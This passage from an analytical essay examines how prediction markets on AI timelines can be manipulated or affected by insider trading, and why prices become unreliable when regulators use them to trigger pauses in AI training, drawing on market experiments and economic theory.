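| $10,000 | $2,877 | $915 | $6,931 |
| $100,000 | $28,768 | $9,152 | $69,315 |
| $1,000,000 | $287,682 | $91,516 | $693,147 |

Many people could gain more than $915 from a headline that traders had doubled their estimate of the chance of AGI. An investor with $10 million in an AI company's shares would recover the loss if the headline raised the share price by 0.01%. A developer raising billions would need an even smaller effect. A campaign group that wants legislators to act on AI might regard $915 as cheap publicity, and a group that opposes regulation could push the price down instead. Nobody knows whether investors or legislators would pay attention to such a headline, but at this cost a manipulator doesn't need a good chance of success.

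The headline may not appear if other traders correct the price first. A trader has to spend $6,931 on No contracts to bring the price back from 40% to 20%. If 20% is right, that trader's expected profit is $915, equal to the manipulator's expected loss.

A 13% return is excellent on a contract that settles next month, but over four years it is only about 3% a year. If the platform pays no interest and a safe investment pays 4%, even a trader who knows the true probability should stop buying No when Yes has fallen to about 32 cents. More than half of the manipulation would remain. Contracts on AI timelines are therefore easier to distort for long periods than contracts on next month's model release.

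### Experiments on manipulation

Early experiments were reassuring. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 or $1,000 on racehorses, then cancelled them before the race. He compared each horse with a similar one he hadn't bet on, to see whether other people followed his bets. A few seemed to, but others bet against them, and the net effect was close to zero. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) notes that the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. But racegoers see many similar races and learn the result the same day, so they are probably harder to mislead than people betting on AGI.

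Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tried the same idea in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential election. Their trades moved prices, which soon returned close to their previous levels. They made only 15 bets in two linked markets, too few to rule out a small lasting effect. They also studied historical attempts to manipulate election betting and found little sign that anyone had distorted prices for long.

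In a 2006 laboratory study by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, half of the traders in some markets earned a bonus for raising the price, whatever the asset was worth. These traders made higher offers, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators. This is good evidence that people can correct for a bias they know about, but in a public market nobody tells traders who the manipulators are or which way they are pushing the price.

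In a more worrying case, David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that a single trader on Intrade, a real-money exchange, supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign and lost close to $4 million. Romney's chances looked better on Intrade than on rival exchanges. The trader may have wanted to encourage Romney's donors and voters, or may simply have believed he would win. Either way, one person with enough money could influence a busy market for two weeks.

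Rasooly and Rozzi ran by far the largest experiment, on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group they bought Yes until the price rose by five percentage points, in the second they bought No until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. They compared average prices in the first two groups. If other traders had made no correction, the gap would have stayed at about ten points.

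| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the average price change caused by the trades remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move, which is worth $2 when donated to charity.

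Real money did not prevent manipulation. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 of them. The average trade cost $15.72 and the most expensive cost $175. Prices in the two groups still differed on each of the next six days. The gap narrowed faster than in the main experiment, but that may only be because the markets were busier. Among markets that had traded in the previous day, other traders undid 43% of the push in the real-money version and 51% in the play-money version.

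Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, other traders reversed 37% of the manipulated price change within a week, compared with 25% across all markets. They reversed 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in the rest, although the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Traders who can check another forecast have less reason to rely on the market's price for information. The Metaculus result is encouraging for AGI contracts, because Metaculus has published AGI forecasts for years.

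Long horizons and disagreement among traders also make AGI contracts more vulnerable to manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would settle after 2025 because such markets are less typical of other platforms, but they noted that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also simulated 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and after a five-point push the price recovered only about 40% of the way. The push was much harder to sustain when all the traders began with the same belief. People's beliefs about AGI are closer to the evenly spread case.

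Rasooly and Rozzi think they may have understated the problem, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the amounts. But they suspect that five-point moves worked well because the new prices still looked plausible. A jump from 20% to 40% with no news might attract more suspicion.

How far a manipulator can move the price also depends on their share of the money in the market. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a rich trader with a biased view moved the price roughly in proportion to that share. The distortion lasted longer when other traders copied the crowd or learned slowly. The wealth-weighted average from the first section gives a similar result. If everyone else averages 20% and a manipulator bets as though certain of Yes, the manipulator needs a quarter of all the money to bring the price to 40%. If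 the other traders have $30,000 between them, that is $10,000. Correcting the price then requires new money, because the other traders have already bet as much as they consider prudent.

### When manipulation improves a price

Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make prices more accurate. Someone who trades to move a price gives better-informed traders a chance to profit. As manipulation becomes more common, good information becomes more profitable, so more people pay to acquire it.

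In Hanson and Oprea's model, other traders know that a manipulator exists but not which price the manipulator wants. They can estimate the likely bias and subtract it, so a predictable push has no effect on the average price. An unpredictable push does move the price, but it also raises the reward for research. The extra research can improve accuracy more than the manipulation reduces it, leaving the market more accurate than it would be without the manipulator.

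The argument holds only if traders expect manipulation, have enough money to bet against it, can learn something useful at a reasonable cost, and receive their profits soon enough to care about them. In the example above, correcting the price earns $915 on average. If finding out that 20% is right takes $5,000 of research, nobody will do it. With b at $100,000, the same correction earns $9,152, which is enough to cover the research. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism therefore helps least in the thin markets that are cheapest to manipulate.

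The condition about research is especially hard to meet for AGI, because a trader might study the question full-time for a year and still not know whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20% or 40%. It is much easier to meet for a contract on whether a company will release a model this month. The Hanson–Oprea argument is therefore fairly convincing for short-term contracts on AI products if they have enough liquidity, but weak for the contracts that make up a timeline.

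Another difficulty with AI contracts is that a few people know things other traders don't, so a large anonymous purchase may come from an employee of an AI company. Traders who suspect this will hesitate to bet against it, which helps a manipulator who is mistaken for an insider.

### Employees who bet on their own company

An insider who trades for profit normally moves the price towards the truth, the opposite of what a manipulator does. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee who, according to its applications chief, Fidji Simo, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes her message from a WIRED report. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

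There may have been others. Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts around OpenAI events, including the launches of Sora and GPT-5, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). In the hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts together bet more than $309,000. The timing suggests insider trading, but nobody has shown that OpenAI staff controlled the accounts. Lucky guesses also look suspicious once analysts know which bets won.

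Prosecutors have gone further in a case involving Google, charging software engineer Michele Spagnuolo with fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026. They allege that he used confidential company data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The data concerned search trends, not AI models. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes it as the first such case against an employee of a public company.

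Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that exchanges have courted insiders on the grounds that their trades provide a useful signal. But insiders can make a market worse over time by driving away the people who trade with them.

Suppose a model release has a 50% chance, and one trader in ten is an insider who knows whether it will happen. The others buy Yes or No at random. If the release is going to happen, 55 of every 100 traders buy Yes: the 10 insiders and half of the other 90. If it isn't, only 45 do. So when someone buys Yes, the probability of a release rises to 55%, and when someone buys No, it falls to 45%. Market makers will therefore lose money on average if they sell Yes for less than 55 cents or buy it for more than 45 cents. The resulting ten-cent gap makes trading expensive for everyone else, including outsiders with useful research.

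Dubach looked for this effect in the 100 busiest markets and found that, in the typical one, better-informed traders added almost nothing to trading costs. This finding may not apply to markets on AI releases, because the sample consisted mostly of markets on cryptocurrency prices and sports results, where relatively few traders could have had inside information.

Insider trades can also reveal secrets. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found signs of insider trading in some categories of market, especially those on military activity. Polymarket publishes every trade under a pseudonym, so fast traders can spot a likely insider and copy the bet. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, warns that insider trades broadcast military plans. An AI company's rivals could learn its launch date in the same way. A leaked commercial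 secret mostly harms the company, but an attacker could also learn from a trade based on a confidential safety test that a model has a dangerous capability.

Finally, insiders may change the event itself. An employee who has bet against a release by Friday could find a reason to delay it until Monday. Under Polymarket's rule, a public statement by an official representative of OpenAI might settle the AGI contract, so a representative who held Yes contracts would have a financial incentive to make one.

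Outsiders can influence some outcomes too. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that traders manipulated the outcomes of short Bitcoin contracts and profited mostly at the expense of ordinary investors. The manipulation largely disappeared in contracts lasting fifteen minutes. An AI contract that depends on one morning's leaderboard has a similar weakness, and averaging the score over several weeks would make it harder to exploit.

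### Company policies and US law

In March 2026, Semafor asked more than 100 companies and financial and professional firms about their policies on insider trading in prediction markets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). Few had explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception and had recently updated its policy to ban staff from using confidential information to bet on Polymarket and Kalshi. Google had no comment. After prosecutors charged the Google engineer, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies in every industry to cover such trades in their policies (*DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets*, 2026).

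These policies can deter employees, but companies can't easily detect trades made through a friend or an anonymous account. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* reports that online observers had flagged the Google engineer's account, AlphaRaccoon, as a suspected insider's before the government acted, and that their work informed the investigation. A more careful trader would have used several accounts and smaller bets.

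The main US regulator of prediction markets is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives. Some states have tried to ban these markets. In July 2026, a federal court blocked Minnesota's ban, ruling that only the CFTC can regulate event contracts that qualify as swaps, a type of derivative. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports the ruling but notes that the legal position is still developing.

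Three parts of US law matter most for AI contracts:

- The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud, which includes trading on information that someone has taken in breach of a duty to its owner. Prosecutors used this rule against the Google engineer, and the charge carries up to ten years in prison.
- Rule 180.2 prohibits deliberate price manipulation, and exchanges may list only contracts that aren't readily susceptible to it.
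- The Commodity Exchange Act bars federal employees from trading on non-public government information. This would cover an official who tests AI models before their release.

The first rule generally doesn't stop a company from trading on its own confidential plans, because derivatives markets exist partly so that firms can hedge. An AI company that bet on its own release date might therefore break an exchange's rules without committing the kind of fraud the Google engineer is accused of.

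The second rule is hard to enforce against someone who buys Yes to create a headline, because prosecutors would have to prove that the trader meant to produce a false price. A trader accused of manipulating an AGI contract could claim to have expected AGI soon, as many people in the industry do.

Exchanges also enforce their own rules. Kalshi investigated a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success (Pollard, 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*). The editor lost his job and was fined more than $20,000, according to Tech Times. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*). Exchanges do look at small trades,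 but these investigations began after the bets had paid off. Someone who manipulates an AGI price expects to lose money, so a search for suspicious winners won't find them.

### How deep a market needs to be

A price is reasonably safe to use if manipulating it costs more than anyone could gain. With Hanson's market maker, a trader who moves a correct price from p to p′ expects to lose

b × [p × ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))]

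For small moves, the expected loss is close to b × (p′ − p)² / [2p(1 − p)], so halving the move cuts its cost by about three quarters. Moving the price from 20% to 25% has an expected loss of 0.007b, or $70 when b is $10,000. A small move is also harder to notice, and it could change a decision if the price is near someone's threshold.

Suppose a manipulator would gain $1 million from a false price. The table shows how large b must be for the expected loss to match that gain. In the last column, the decision-maker uses the 90-day average price and other traders correct the price every day, so the manipulator has to push it 90 times.

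| Move | b needed if one push is enough | b needed for 90 daily pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | $143 million | $1.6 million |
| 20% to 40% | $10.9 million | $121,000 |

Using an average makes protection much cheaper. A market with b at $1.6 million could cost its sponsor up to $1.1 million, compared with $99 million for the market in the first column. The foundation in the earlier example had a threshold of 25%, so a push from 20% to 25% is the one it should worry about. It should be willing to spend only $670,000, which is less than the $1.1 million, but several funders could share the cost.

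The figures in the last column also depend on other traders correcting the price every day, but traders on Manifold undid only a quarter of the average push in a week. If traders took a full week to correct each push, the manipulator would need only 13 pushes in 90 days, and b would have to be about seven times larger. Paying interest on positions would encourage faster correction.

Order books have no fixed b, but an analyst can make a similar check by adding up, on several randomly chosen days, the cost of buying or selling enough contracts to move the midpoint by five points. The analyst should use the lowest figure, because a manipulator can wait until the book is thin. Some traders will step in only after a price looks wrong, so the book may understate the cost of moving the price. Counting on those traders would be unwise for a contract with $10 of trading in a day.

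For a planner who reads the price alongside Metaculus and expert surveys, it may be enough that distorting the price costs several thousand dollars, since few people would pay that much to influence one input among many. A price that could sway a large grant or a regulation should cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to distort for the whole averaging period. Polymarket's AGI contract barely meets the first standard, if at all, and falls far short of the second.

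## Does a price stay informative once someone acts on it?

Even a price that nobody can afford to manipulate may be a poor guide to policy, because traders will try to predict the policy too. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI model passes a demanding test by the end of 2028, and a regulator announces that it will pause the training of large models if the price rises above 50 cents. Every trader knows that the chance of a model passing is 80% without a pause and 20% with one.

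No price is consistent with these facts, because any price above 50 cents is too high and any other price is too low. If the contract trades at 80 cents, the regulator will pause training, which makes the contract worth 20 cents. If it trades at 20 cents, the regulator will do nothing, which makes it worth 80 cents.

The trigger works in some other situations. If the chance without a pause is 40%, the contract trades at 40 cents and the regulator leaves developers alone. If a pause would lower the chance only from 80% to 60%, the contract trades at 60 cents and the pause goes ahead. The trigger fails when the chance without a pause is above the threshold and a pause would bring it below, which is presumably the situation the regulator had in mind.

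### A gradual response

The regulator could respond less abruptly. Suppose the chance of a pause rises evenly from zero at a price of 30 cents to certainty at 70 cents. At a price p in between, the chance of a pause is (p − 0.3)/0.4. A pause lowers the chance of a pass by 0.6, so the price must satisfy

p = 0.8 − 0.6 × (p − 0.3)/0.4

The consistent price is 50 cents. At that price traders consider a pause as likely as not, and the average of 80% and 20% is 50%. But the price hardly moves when the underlying danger changes.

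| Chance of a pass without a pause | Price | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37¢ | 17% |
| 60% | 45¢ | 38% |
| 80% | 50¢ | 50% |
| 90% | 52¢ | 55% |

A regulator that knows its own rule can work backwards from the price to the underlying chance in the first column. But near 52 cents, each cent corresponds to about six percentage points of that chance. If buyers' and sellers' prices were 5.6 cents apart, as in Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation, the regulator couldn't distinguish a 75% chance from certainty. It would also have to know how much a pause lowers the chance, which may be what it is least sure about.

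### When a policymaker can learn from a price

Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied this problem in monetary policy. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, they considered a central bank that sets policy using private forecasts of inflation, including those implicit in asset prices. If the bank strictly targets these forecasts, there is typically no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no set of forecasts that stays correct once the bank responds to them. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

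*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) examines the same difficulty in companies and banks. A middling share price may mean that the chief executive is bad but investors expect the board to appoint a new one, or that the chief executive isn't bad enough to replace. The board can't tell which from the price alone.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a pause always lowers the chance of a pass by 40 points, and the regulator wants to pause only if the chance would otherwise exceed 50%. If traders expect the regulator to get this right, a price of 40 cents could mean either that the chance is 80% without a pause and the regulator will pause, or that it is 40% without a pause and the regulator won't.

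The regulator needs its own evidence to tell these apart. If its tests are accurate to within 15 points and put the chance at 70%, the true figure must be 80% and the regulator should pause. In the model, this works as long as the regulator's error is less than half the effect of the intervention, or 20 points here. With a larger error, no consistent price exists. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which market makers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

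So a market price can add to a regulator's own information but can't replace it, even though the model assumes that traders know the fundamentals perfectly. Bond and colleagues report that American bank supervisors make substantial use of market data, but those supervisors also examine banks directly. An AI regulator without access to developers' unreleased models would be in a much weaker position.

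Bond and colleagues tested several remedies, including a second contract that pays if the regulator intervenes. In their model, this contract solves the problem however poor the regulator's own information is. If the test contract is at 40 cents, the underlying chance is 80% when the pause contract is near $1 and 40% when it is near zero. Traders already bet on American interest-rate decisions in this way, through federal funds futures. The intervention has to be public and easy to verify, as a formal pause on training would be.

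Promising in advance to follow the price doesn't solve the problem, because a regulator bound by a rule that depends only on the price must still depart from its preferred policy over a range of probabilities at least as wide as the intervention's effect. In the example, it might pause only some of the time when the chance is between 50% and 90%. A well-designed rule does at least give a consistent price, unlike the simple trigger at 50 cents.

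*The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) gives a more general condition. If a regulator has no information of its own, the price can reflect traders' information only if the asset's expected value still varies with that information after the regulator responds. The paper's example is a regulator that injects cash into a failing insurer to hold its risk of bankruptcy at 1%. If the regulator knows only what it learns from the market, it offsets every dollar of bad news with a dollar of cash. Over the range where it intervenes, the insurer's value no longer depends on its financial health, so traders can't profit from revealing what they know. A regulator with some prior knowledge would react more cautiously, and the price would become informative again.

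If the regulator has private information, strong policies also lead traders to bet less on what they know about the fundamentals, because they can't predict how the regulator will act. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) likewise found that speculators may have less incentive to trade on their information when a government learns from the price.

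In Siemroth's model, policies with a modest effect on the asset work better than drastic ones. A policymaker who prefers drastic policies should publish its information before trading starts, though secrecy can be better when policy mildly offsets shocks. A pause on AI training would be a very drastic policy, so a regulator considering one should probably publish its test results before trading starts. However, a developer may give the regulator less access if it knows the results will become public, a problem Bond and colleagues raise for banks.

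### An added reward for manipulation

A price trigger gives people a much stronger reason to move the price. A company with a billion-dollar training run at stake would gain by keeping the contract below 50 cents, and a rival or a campaign group might gain by pushing it above.

The manipulation could even be profitable. Suppose the contract with the 50-cent trigger trades at 49 cents because nobody wants to set off the pause. A trader buys 10,000 No contracts for $5,100, then spends $500 on Yes contracts to lift the price above 50 cents. The regulator pauses training, and each No contract is now worth 80 cents on average. The trader gains $2,900 on the No contracts and loses about $300 on the Yes contracts. Other traders who foresee this will refuse to buy Yes at 49 cents, and trading may stop.

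Some cryptocurrency projects face similar attacks when they adopt whichever proposals traders expect to raise the value of the project's token. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, describes how a proposer can raise the token's price in the market whose trades stand only if the proposal passes, without adding any value. It concludes that such a system can't yet run safely without human reviewers.

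### Conditional contracts and selection

The usual way to avoid a self-defeating trigger is to trade two contracts, one conditional on a pause and the other on no pause. In the opening example, these would trade at 20 and 80 cents, and the regulator could read the effect of a pause from the prices.

This fails when the regulator knows something that traders don't. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and traders can't tell which. Without a pause, a model has a 90% chance of passing the test if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. A pause lowers these chances to 50% and 10%. The regulator has seen confidential test results, and it pauses in 80% of fast cases and 20% of slow ones.

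| Decision | Fast progress | Slow progress | True average | Conditional price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 90% | 30% | 60% | 42¢ |
| Pause | 50% | 10% | 30% | 42¢ |

If the regulator doesn't pause, progress is probably slow. There is only a one-in-five chance that it is fast, so the no-pause contract is worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30, or 42 cents. If the regulator does pause, progress is probably fast, and the pause contract is also worth 42 cents. A pause halves the chance of a pass from 60% to 30%, but an official who compared the two prices would conclude that a pause has no effect.

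In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this problem undermines the whole idea of using conditional markets to choose policies. Such a market estimates how likely an outcome is in cases where a decision is made, which can differ from how likely the decision itself would make it. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, largely because they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Similarly, a government that paused AI training would probably restrict chip sales too, so the price of a contract conditional on a pause would partly reflect the chip policy.

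Letting the market make the decision doesn't help either. Dynomight imagines a bent coin that will be flipped only if its contract closes above 50 cents, with refunds otherwise. Suppose a trader thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, for an average of 40%. If other traders are likely to discover which it is, the trader should pay well over 40 cents, because the bet will probably go ahead only if the chance of heads is 60%.

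This can even rank the worse option first. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is slightly better, but coin B's contract is worth more if the truth about coin B may come out before the market closes, because buyers would then get a refund if it always lands tails and win if it always lands heads.

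Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this while the exchange cancels bets below a threshold. Two traders may agree completely about what will happen if the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would happen otherwise. They will value the contract equally, so its price can't reflect their disagreement. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but recommends treating their prices as sceptically as any other observational statistics.

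### Hanson's replies

Hanson had written about this bias since 1999, and he thinks it is avoidable. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone makes the decision after that. If the decision immediately follows the price and uses no further information, the bias disappears.

A test of the two coins on Manifold partly supports Dynomight. Bolton Bailey ran the markets and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before they closed. Before the reveal, traders had bid coin B far above coin A, as predicted, but the closing prices were right.

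Dynomight then described a version in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and a 1-in-30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B. Either event is equally likely to come first, so before any reveal coin B is worth

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59)

or about 74 cents. Choosing coin B by mistake costs only one percentage point here. But a coin with just a 45% chance of being the good kind would still trade at about 62 cents and beat coin A.

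Hanson accepts that prices in this version are badly biased, and he advises against running markets that way. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a separate market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. For example, an AI regulator could decide on the first Monday of each month whether to pause training or wait, and measure prices in the hour before each decision.

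He also wants people with inside information about the decision to trade, or to publish what they know. For AI, officials who test models would have the most useful information, but US law bars them from trading on it, so they would have to publish it. In the example above, publication would remove the bias, because if everyone knew that progress was fast, the contracts would trade at 90 and 50 cents.

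I find Hanson's reply convincing for a scheduled decision based on public evidence, but less so for an AI pause, which a government would probably order in a hurry after seeing secret information.

### Choosing at random

Using market prices to make decisions also gives traders a reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a rule that always takes the action with the highest predicted chance of success. They proved that under this rule, in a market with several traders, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

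For example, a regulator is choosing between two safety policies. Policy A is correctly priced at a 70% chance of success. Policy B is priced at 20%, but one trader knows that its chance is 60%. If the trader corrects the price to 60%, the regulator still chooses A, the exchange refunds the trades on B, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader pushes the price to 71% just before the market closes, the regulator chooses B, the worse policy. With Hanson's market maker and b set to $10,000, the trader then makes about $3,500 on average.

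The known remedy is to choose partly at random. Every policy must have some chance of being chosen, and the market must divide each payout by the chance that its policy is chosen. If the regulator has a 5% chance of choosing B, trades on B pay 20 times as much when it does. The trader's expected profit on B is then the same whatever B's chance of being chosen, so exaggeration no longer helps. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) reports earlier proofs that decision markets built on scoring rules can reward honesty just as well as ordinary prediction markets do, and shows how to achieve the same expected payoffs with contracts that people can trade.

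Randomising an AI pause would be expensive. The table's assumptions are that the wrong decision costs society $20 billion and that the sponsor runs a market maker with a liquidity parameter, b, of $100,000 and an opening price of 50%.

| Chance of overriding the better decision | Expected cost of overrides | Payout multiplier | Most the sponsor can lose if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | 100 | $6.9 million |
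| 5% | $1 billion | 20 | $1.4 million |
| 10% | $2 billion | 10 | $0.7 million |

Rarer overrides do less damage but require larger payouts. Traders would have to deposit enough to cover their own multiplied losses, which would discourage many of them. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang 2020) describes insurance that would shift the sponsor's risk to a third party. But insurance can't remove the harm to society, and a minister would struggle to explain that a dangerous training run went ahead because of a random draw.

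Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a less disruptive form of randomisation: rejecting about 5% of the changes that decision-makers would otherwise adopt. Whether this is safe for AI depends on what counts as a change. If developers may train freely and a pause is the change, the regulator would cancel one pause in twenty. If developers need a licence for each large run, the regulator would refuse one in twenty of the licences it would otherwise grant, which would cost developers money but wouldn't let a dangerous run proceed. Hanson's proposal therefore fits a licensing system much better.

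A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that random rejections help little if the contract counts them together with ordinary ones. In the fast-and-slow example, cancelling 5% of pauses at random would raise the no-pause price only from 42 to 44 cents. A contract that counted only those random cancellations would trade at 78 cents, compared with 42 cents for the pauses that go ahead. The 36-point difference correctly measures how much a pause lowers the chance in the cases where the regulator wants one. But the exchange would refund almost every trade, so few people would bother to study the question.

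### Steering by a price

Some economists would go further and adjust policy continuously to keep a market forecast on target. The best-known proposal comes from Scott Sumner, who wants central banks to target nominal GDP, the economy's total output at current prices. The bank would offer to buy and sell contracts on future nominal GDP at a fixed price equal to its target. If traders expected nominal GDP to exceed the target, they would buy, and the bank would tighten monetary policy until they stopped.

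An AI regulator could do the same with a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Suppose it wants the median date for AGI to be the end of 2035. It would offer Yes and No contracts on AGI arriving by then for 50 cents each, lower the limit when traders bought Yes, and raise it when they bought No.

Bernanke and Woodford's result applies here. If traders trust the regulator to meet its target, the contract is worth 50 cents whatever happens in research, and nobody can profit by trading on a breakthrough. The regulator therefore doesn't learn of the breakthrough and doesn't adjust the limit. Siemroth found that noise can keep such a market informative. If the price gives the regulator only a noisy signal of what traders know, the regulator can't offset their information completely, and they can still profit from it. Even so, Woodford reports in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as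 a Monetary Policy Strategy* that the central banks best known for inflation-forecast targeting, such as the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank, set policy using their own projections.

The analogy with monetary policy also fails in several ways. Statisticians publish GDP every quarter, so a central bank soon learns whether it has done too much or too little, and can correct its mistakes. AGI arrives once, if at all, and the contract pays out when it is too late to change the limit on computing power. A central bank also controls its own currency, whereas one country's limit doesn't bind developers elsewhere, and better algorithms can make up for less computing power. Nobody knows by how many years a given limit would delay AGI.

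A fixed date is also a strange target. At the end of 2028, a median AGI arrival date of 2035 implies a yearly chance of arrival of about 9%. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2033, keeping the median at 2035 requires a yearly chance of 29%, and a year later it requires 50%. The regulator would have to speed up AI by loosening the limit again and again as the date approached. Targeting the yearly chance would avoid this problem, but not the others.

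### Uses that avoid the problem

A price stays informative if the decision barely affects the event. The foundation considering a $10 million safety programme can use an AGI price safely, because its grant won't noticeably affect AGI's arrival date. A government can do the same when it decides how many AI specialists to hire or whether to build a testing laboratory.

Even a regulator with the power to pause training could use a trigger to start an investigation instead. In the opening example, suppose a price above 50 cents leads to an investigation, which has a one-in-four chance of ending in a pause. The contract is then worth 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65, or 65 cents, which is above the trigger, so the investigation goes ahead. The trigger has a consistent price as long as traders put the chance that an investigation ends in a pause below one half. A second contract on the pause itself would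 help the regulator interpret the first.

These designs need testing with real people. *When Can Decision Makers Learn from Financial Market Prices?* (Siemroth, 2021) shows that some companies' internal prediction markets are badly designed for decisions, and how to fix them. But *Improving decisions with market information* (Dianat and Siemroth, 2021) compared two designs in a laboratory, and managers made worse decisions with the one that theory favoured until participants learned how the market was meant to work. After that, both designs led to similarly good decisions, though the favoured one had less mispricing.

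In an AI version of the experiment, researchers could give each trader a private clue about whether progress is fast or slow, and ask a volunteer regulator to decide whether to order a pause. They would compare four markets: one whose price the regulator never sees, one with a price trigger, one with a trigger and a second contract on the pause, and one with conditional contracts. Because they would know the true state in each round, they could count wrong pauses and measure how far each price is from the right answer. Half of the groups should receive an explanation of the market first.

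A funder could then try conditional contracts on small grants, where random decisions do little harm. For each application, traders would bet on whether a stated result would occur with the grant and without it. If the funder decided half of the applications by coin toss and left the rest to its staff, it could check whether prices predicted results better for the random half. An 18-point bias, like the gap between 60% and 42% in the example, would be about twice its standard error after 30 random refusals or 30 random approvals. The funder would need about 60 coin tosses to get 30 refusals, and so about 120 applications.
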